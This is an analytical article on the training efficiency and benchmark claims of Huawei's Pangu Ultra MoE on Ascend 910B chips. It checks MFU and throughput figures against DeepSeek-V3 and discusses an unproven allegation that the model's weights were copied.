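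Huawei objects that DualPipe doubles the memory for parameters and still has a large bubble. DeepSeek says the second copy adds little memory because it spreads each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, but Huawei spreads them over only 32 chips. Eight experts in each of four layers come to about 1.5 billion parameters per chip, and a second set of weights and gradients would take 6 to 9 GB of the 64 GB available, depending on the precision of the gradients. The same calculation gives 3 to 4 GB for DeepSeek's layout. The objection about memory is reasonable for Huawei's settings.

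However, in February 2025, more than two months before Huawei's report, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2025) showed in *DualPipe could be better without the Dual* that the second copy is unnecessary. They cut the pipeline in half and fold it into a V shape, so that each chip holds one early and one late stretch of the model, each half as long as before. This doubles the traffic between stages, as do Huawei's two virtual stages. DeepSeek adopted the change under the name DualPipeV.

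The complaint about the bubble is harder to understand. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass and spends half that time on weight gradients, DeepSeek's formula gives a bubble of about 7% for 16 stages and 64 micro-batches, compared with 10.5% for Huawei's schedule.

*SLAI T-Rex* also rejects DualPipeV, partly because it would roughly double the parameters on each chip. That contradicts the comparison by Qi and colleagues, in which DualPipeV needs no extra parameter memory. The other reason is more convincing. All-to-All exchanges with experts made up only 14.5% of communication time, so hiding them would have gained little. But the team measured this on a CloudMatrix 384 system, which has very fast links between chips, so the result may not apply to the cluster that trained Pangu Ultra MoE.

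### Saving memory

If a chip runs out of memory, the training run stops with an error. Uneven routing makes this more likely, because a chip that receives more tokens than expected also has to store more activations.

With even routing and sequences of 4,096 tokens, sorting the tokens by expert produces 8,192 token vectors per micro-batch on each chip in each MoE layer, which take up about 126 MB. A plain pipeline with 16 stages keeps up to 16 micro-batches in progress at once, so the vectors for four layers can take up about 8 GB per chip. A pipeline with virtual stages typically needs somewhat more.

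Instead of recomputing whole layers, Huawei recomputes only selected steps. Its advice implies roughly this order as memory gets shorter:

1. The activation function inside the experts, which frees the most memory for the time it takes.
2. The sorting of tokens by expert, which frees the most memory overall.
3. The keys and values in attention. MLA first compresses these, which is slow, and then expands them. Huawei keeps the small compressed version and repeats only the expansion.
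4. The queries in attention as well, if memory is extremely tight.

Some results take too much computation to produce twice. The backward pass needs the experts' outputs to calculate gradients for the router's weights, and recomputing them would mean running the experts again. Huawei instead moves these outputs to the server's main memory, a technique called swapping, and starts fetching them back one micro-batch before the chip needs them. The transfers run alongside other computation so that the chip doesn't sit idle waiting for them.

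For the actual training, Huawei used the first three kinds of recomputation together with swapping, and kept the queries in memory. DeepSeek, which also recomputes the expansion step in MLA, saved enough memory overall to train without tensor parallelism.

### Moving experts between chips

The load-balancing loss still leaves some chips with more tokens than others. In a given layer, the same chip would repeatedly finish last while the rest of its group waited.

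Huawei evens out the load by changing which experts share a chip. Suppose two chips hold two experts each, and the four experts have recently received 500, 300, 150 and 50 tokens per step. If the two busiest experts share a chip, it processes 800 tokens and the other chip processes 200. Pairing the busiest with the least busy changes the split to 550 and 450, so the busier chip has 50 tokens more than an even share instead of 300.

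The software predicts each expert's load from a moving average of recent training steps. This works because the load usually changes gradually, but after a sudden shift the predictions would be inaccurate until the average adjusted. The software then looks for a better arrangement with a greedy algorithm, which makes the best available choice at each stage without revisiting earlier ones.

Moving an expert also means moving the numbers the optimizer keeps for it. At 14 bytes per parameter, that comes to about 660 MB, which would take 26 milliseconds over a 200-gigabit link. Replacing all 32 experts on a chip would take almost a second, or 5% of a training step. Huawei therefore rearranges a layer only when its load has become more uneven. During supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which the model learns from example answers, the load is stable enough that one rearrangement suffices.

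Tang and colleagues say that the method can reduce the imbalance between chips by 80% to 90%, and that it raised MFU by a relative 10%. If waiting time is proportional to the imbalance, these figures imply that waiting for the busiest chips had been adding roughly 12% to each step. Rearranging the experts can't help when a single expert receives more tokens than a whole chip's fair share, which, with eight experts per chip, is more than eight times the average expert's load.

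## Checking the utilization figure and the comparison with DeepSeek

Tang and colleagues report that throughput rose from 0.61 to 1.46 million tokens per second as Huawei went from about 4,000 to about 6,000 NPUs and raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. These figures are consistent, since using 1.5 times as many chips 1.59 times as efficiently would multiply throughput by 2.38, and the reported increase is a factor of 2.39. Without the extra chips, throughput would have risen by about 59% instead of 139%.

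They also list the cumulative gain after each group of changes. The MFU levels and separate gains below follow from their figures:

| Change | Cumulative gain | MFU | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 18.9% | – |
| Selective recomputation and swapping | 15.8% | 21.9% | 15.8% |
| Pairing forward and backward passes | 28.6% | 24.3% | 11.1% |
| Faster instructions from the CPU | 49.2% | 28.2% | 16.0% |
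| Fused operators | 58.7% | 30.0% | 6.4% |

The CPU work helped as much as the memory savings. Servers fell behind at different times when issuing instructions, and each delay could make the rest of the cluster wait. Huawei tied training processes to particular CPU cores, removed operations that forced chips to synchronize, and let the CPUs queue instructions ahead of time. Fused operators combine several small steps into one, so the chip doesn't write every intermediate result to memory.

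The size of each gain depends partly on the order in which Huawei made the changes. The table has no separate row for the 10% gain from moving experts between chips, so that gain is either part of another row or missing from the table.

### Does the throughput fit an MFU of 30%?

The throughput of 1.46 million tokens per second fits a cluster with 48 copies of the model and sequences of 4,096 tokens. The number of copies and the sequence length are inferences, but the obvious alternatives fit worse. With 44 copies, the cluster would have 5,632 chips, which also rounds to 6,000, but the throughput would be only 1.34 million. Sequences of 8,192 tokens would require half as many micro-batches, which is inconsistent with the reported pipeline bubble.

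The MFU is harder to check. Six operations per active parameter per token give

$$\frac{6 \times 39 \times 10^{9} \times 1.46 \times 10^{6}}{6{,}144} \approx 56 \text{ trillion operations per second per chip}$$

If that is 30% of the peak, the peak is about 185 trillion. This estimate leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with the others in its sequence. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its hardware, gives two speeds per GPU that can be used to estimate that part. The speed is 432 trillion operations per second counting the whole attention matrix, and 385 trillion counting only the half in which each token is compared with earlier ones. At 1,542 tokens per second per GPU, the difference is about 30 billion operations per token, so the whole matrix takes about 61 billion.

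Pangu Ultra MoE has as many layers and attention heads as DeepSeek-V3. If its heads are also the same size, its attention costs the same for sequences of equal length. The implied peak then depends on the counting rule:

| Operations counted | Operations per token | Peak implied by 30.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters only | 234 billion | 185 trillion/s |
| Plus half the attention matrix | 265 billion | 210 trillion/s |
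| Plus the whole attention matrix | 295 billion | 234 trillion/s |
| The same, plus a complete second forward pass | 393 billion | 312 trillion/s |

Counting the whole attention matrix, the method gives 436 trillion operations per second per GPU for DeepSeek-V3, within 1% of DeepSeek's own figure.

Tang and colleagues identify the chip as the Ascend 910B but don't give its variant or peak speed. Commonly quoted peaks in BF16, the 16-bit number format usual in training, range from about 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* indirectly supports the upper part of this range. It equates 16,000 of the newer Ascend 910C chips with 5,000 to 5,500 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in "full precision". If that means BF16 and a Blackwell GPU peaks at about 2,250 trillion operations per second, a 910C peaks at roughly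 700 to 770 trillion. The 910C combines two 910B-type processors, so each would peak at about 350 to 390 trillion.

Huawei's small test on 128 NPUs also suggests a peak well above 185 trillion operations per second per chip. In that test, 64 sequences of 8,192 tokens took 3.40 seconds, or about 1,200 tokens per second per chip. The listed dimensions imply 18 or 25 billion active parameters, depending on whether each expert has two or three matrices. Even without counting attention, each chip would have performed 131 or 183 trillion useful operations per second. With a peak of 185 trillion, MFU would be 71% or 99%, both implausibly high. This check depends on the listed dimensions being correct, but they conflict with the stated size of the test model.

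With a peak of 313 trillion, the figure often quoted for one variant, Pangu Ultra MoE's MFU would be about 18% counting parameters only and 22% with the whole attention matrix. Several assumptions could reconcile this with 30.0%:

- **A second forward pass.** The formula that Narayanan and colleagues published for Megatron-LM in 2021 includes one, because they recomputed every layer. Huawei's training software builds on Megatron, and this count fits a peak of 313 trillion almost exactly. The match may be a coincidence. Huawei recomputed only selected steps, so such a count would include arithmetic that the chips didn't do.
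- **A lower peak.** Huawei may have used a slower variant, or divided by a speed that the chips can sustain in practice instead of their nominal maximum.
- **A larger model count.** Including the MTP layer would add a few percent, and larger attention heads would add more.

Without the peak and the counting rule, nobody outside Huawei can tell which of these applies. The mismatch makes the 30.0% figure unsafe to compare with other companies' MFUs, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. The relative gain of 58.7% is more reliable, because the baseline figures imply almost the same peak as the final ones (184 trillion when counting parameters only). Huawei apparently used the same rule for both, so any peculiarity in it cancels out.

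### DeepSeek-V3's training run

Tokens per second are a better basis for comparison because they don't depend on how operations are counted. The operation counts below include the whole attention matrix.

| | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 Ascend 910B (inferred) | 2,048 Nvidia H800 |
| Tokens per second, whole cluster | 1.46 million | 3.16 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 238 | 1,542 |
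| Chip-hours per trillion tokens | 1.17 million | 180,000 |
| Useful operations per second per chip | About 70 trillion | 432 trillion |
| Reported MFU | 30.0% | 43.7% (38.9% with half the attention matrix) |

DeepSeek thus processed more than twice as many tokens per second with a third as many chips. The GPU-hours in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply a speed that agrees with the measured rate of 272.8 billion tokens per day in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*.

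Each H800 did about 6.2 times as much useful arithmetic per second as each 910B, and much of that gap comes from the hardware. The H800's BF16 peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, 3.2 times the 910B's 313 trillion. DeepSeek also did most of its matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format that the H800 processes twice as fast as BF16. Huawei probably didn't have this option, since even the later 910C has no native FP8 support, according to Tech Buzz China. The higher BF16 peak would explain a factor of 3.2, and the remaining factor of about two comes from FP8 and better use of the chip, in unknown proportions.

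FP8 also inflates DeepSeek's MFU, because DeepSeek divides by the BF16 peak. Dividing by the FP8 peak would lower the figure from 43.7% to about 22%, which is too low because some of the arithmetic, including attention, still ran in higher precision. A fair figure would lie between the two, so the reported MFUs don't show that DeepSeek used its chips more efficiently than Huawei did.

Time spent waiting in the pipeline, known as the bubble, doesn't explain the gap either. DeepSeek measured a bubble of 2.06 seconds in a 19.93-second step, or 10.3%, and Huawei calculated 10.49% for its own schedule. DeepSeek's figure gives some support to Huawei's complaint that DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule still had a large bubble, but Huawei's schedule was apparently no better.

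### The 41% claim and later Ascend runs

Less than a month after the first report, Huawei claimed 41% utilization on about ten thousand chips. Zhao attributes the gain to better overlap of communication and computation, adaptive memory management, faster operators, and rearranging data so that each copy of the model has a similar amount of attention to compute. These explanations are plausible, and the first report had said more improvements were coming. If Huawei used the same peak and counting rule as before, each chip would process about 325 tokens per second, and ten thousand chips would roughly match the throughput of DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs.

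But the article gives no throughput or sequence length. The sequence length matters because longer sequences need more attention operations per token. If Huawei counts the whole attention matrix, going from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens would add another 61 billion operations per token to the MFU numerator, although the chips can skip half of them. MFU could then rise by more than hardware use actually improves.

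Other organizations have trained large models on Ascend chips. China Telecom trained its TeleChat2 series on up to 8,000 of them, after using 640 Nvidia A100 GPUs for an earlier version, according to *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). Liu and colleagues describe a model in the later TeleChat3-MoE series that has over a trillion parameters and was trained on 8,192 devices. They claim high MFU but give no percentage.

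The figures for a 438-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of useful throughput per device. A step on 4,096 devices took about 40 seconds, apparently with 16,384 sequences. If each sequence had 4,096 tokens, each device processed about 410 tokens per second. The model's dimensions imply roughly 24 billion active parameters. Counting the whole attention matrix, each device therefore did about 80 trillion useful operations per second. That is slightly more than the 70 trillion for Pangu Ultra MoE, though the sequence length is a guess.

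Liu and colleagues also found large losses outside the model's arithmetic. A power-saving feature treated the many short operations in MoE layers as idle time and lowered the chips' clock speed. Correcting this raised throughput by 25% to 30% on 4,096 devices. Reserving CPU cores for training and isolating other processes added 10% to 15% in large configurations, similar to Huawei's gain from its CPU work.

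*SLAI T-Rex* reports an MFU of 34.22% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, 2.93 times the 11.67% reached with openly available settings. The difference shows how much performance can still depend on expert tuning. The backward pass of DeepSeek's sparse attention alone took 17% of computing time while leaving most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

This result, like the TeleChat3-MoE report, isn't independent of Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that the research group included Huawei and used at least 1,000 chips. These runs are good evidence that Huawei's methods work on more than one model, but weaker evidence that customers can get the same results without Huawei's help.

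Huawei says it also pretrained openPangu-2.0-Pro entirely on the 910B. Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI Drops Weights and Code* (2026) calls it potentially the first open-weight model above 500 billion parameters trained without Nvidia GPUs. That overlooks Pangu Ultra MoE, which Huawei released nine months earlier and also described as trained on Ascend.

### Test scores

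The other half of Huawei's claim concerns quality. Tang and colleagues compared the finished chat model with DeepSeek-R1 and with DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update of V3 from March 2025, on 12 general tests:

| Test | Subject | Pangu Ultra MoE | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval | Chinese exams | 90.8 | 91.8 | 87.9 |
| CLUEWSC | Chinese pronouns | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
| C-SimpleQA | Facts, in Chinese | 70.3 | 63.7 | 72.4 |
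| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 84.9 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| MMLU | Broad knowledge | 91.5 | 90.8 | 87.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 83.5 | 84.0 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2024 | Mathematics | 81.3 | 79.8 | 59.4 |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 70.0 | 70.0 | 39.8 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.3 | 71.5 | 68.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | 64.3 | 65.9 | 49.2 |
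| MBPP+ | Short programs | 81.2 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

Pangu Ultra MoE led R1 on seven tests, tied on two and trailed on three. "Comparable" is a fair description, but most differences are too small to establish a winner. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the 1.5-point lead is less than half a problem. The lead on MATH500 is half a problem out of 500. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, the 3.8-point difference is seven or eight questions, which could still be chance.

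The 6.6-point lead on C-SimpleQA is too large for that, but it may reflect R1's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek attributed the low score mainly to safety training, which made the model refuse some questions, and said that R1 would otherwise score above 70%.

Testing conditions may differ too. Huawei marks only one of R1's 12 scores, on MBPP+, as its own measurement. The others presumably come from published results, which may be based on different prompts or numbers of attempts. The models may also have seen the questions in training. The AIME 2024 problems were public long before either model came out. The 2025 competition took place after R1's release in January 2025 but before Huawei's report, so only Pangu Ultra MoE could have trained on those problems, though there is no evidence that it did.

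V3-0324 is a poor comparison for the harder tests because it isn't a reasoning model. R1 and Pangu Ultra MoE were trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and three quarters of Huawei's fine-tuning examples involved reasoning. Pangu Ultra MoE led V3-0324 by 21.9 points on AIME 2024 but only 2.3 on MMLU-Pro, and it trailed on C-SimpleQA and IF-Eval. R1 has the same architecture as V3-0324 and was developed from the original V3, yet it beat V3-0324 by a similar 20.4 points on AIME 2024, so the large leads mostly reflect reasoning training. To compare pretraining on Ascend and Nvidia chips, one would want scores for the base models before fine-tuning, which Tang and colleagues don't give.

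No independent test results for the open weights have come to light. Such tests would be useful but wouldn't directly check the scores from May 2025, because the weights Huawei released are for a later version, V1.1. Testers would also have to state which of the model's two modes they used. The model reasons at length by default, according to Ascend Community (昇腾社区).

### The dispute over the model's origin

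*盘古之殇* (July 2025), an anonymous letter whose writer claimed to work on the Pangu models, alleges that the team began training a 718-billion-parameter model patterned on DeepSeek's after the release of DeepSeek-V3 and R1. It says one laboratory loaded DeepSeek-V3's weights, froze them and continued training from there, while other employees trained a separate 718B model from scratch. It doesn't say which of the two Huawei published.

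The allegation is unproven. The writer offered no internal records, citing a fear of being identified, and said that parts of the account came from colleagues. The letter does support Huawei on one point, saying that the company trains its large models mainly on Ascend chips.

Huawei's well-known denial concerns the much smaller Pangu Pro MoE, not the 718B model. On 4 July 2025, a group or person called HonestAGI published an analysis reporting an extraordinary correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied the next day that Pangu Pro MoE was not the result of further training on another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that the lab acknowledged using some open-source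 code and said it had followed the licenses. Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower* covers the denial and the anonymous allegations together, so readers could easily assume that Huawei answered both. No public reply about the 718B model has come to light.

The architectural likeness to DeepSeek-V3 doesn't show whether Pangu Ultra MoE reused its weights, because anyone can build a model from a published design and train it from random starting values. Comparing the two models' weights, which are public, would be much more informative. Pangu Ultra MoE's token vectors are 512 numbers longer than DeepSeek-V3's, so someone reusing DeepSeek's matrices would have had to enlarge them. The original values should still be recognizable as blocks within the larger matrices if they were kept frozen, but further training could have made them harder to recognize. HonestAGI's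 analysis didn't cover the 718B model, and no published comparison of its weights with DeepSeek-V3's has surfaced.

If the allegation were true of the published model, the test scores would be much weaker evidence that Huawei can pretrain such a model from scratch. The throughput figures would be less affected, because a chip takes just as long to multiply copied weights as original ones. But if some weights were frozen, training could skip their gradients, and the usual estimate of six operations per parameter would be too high.
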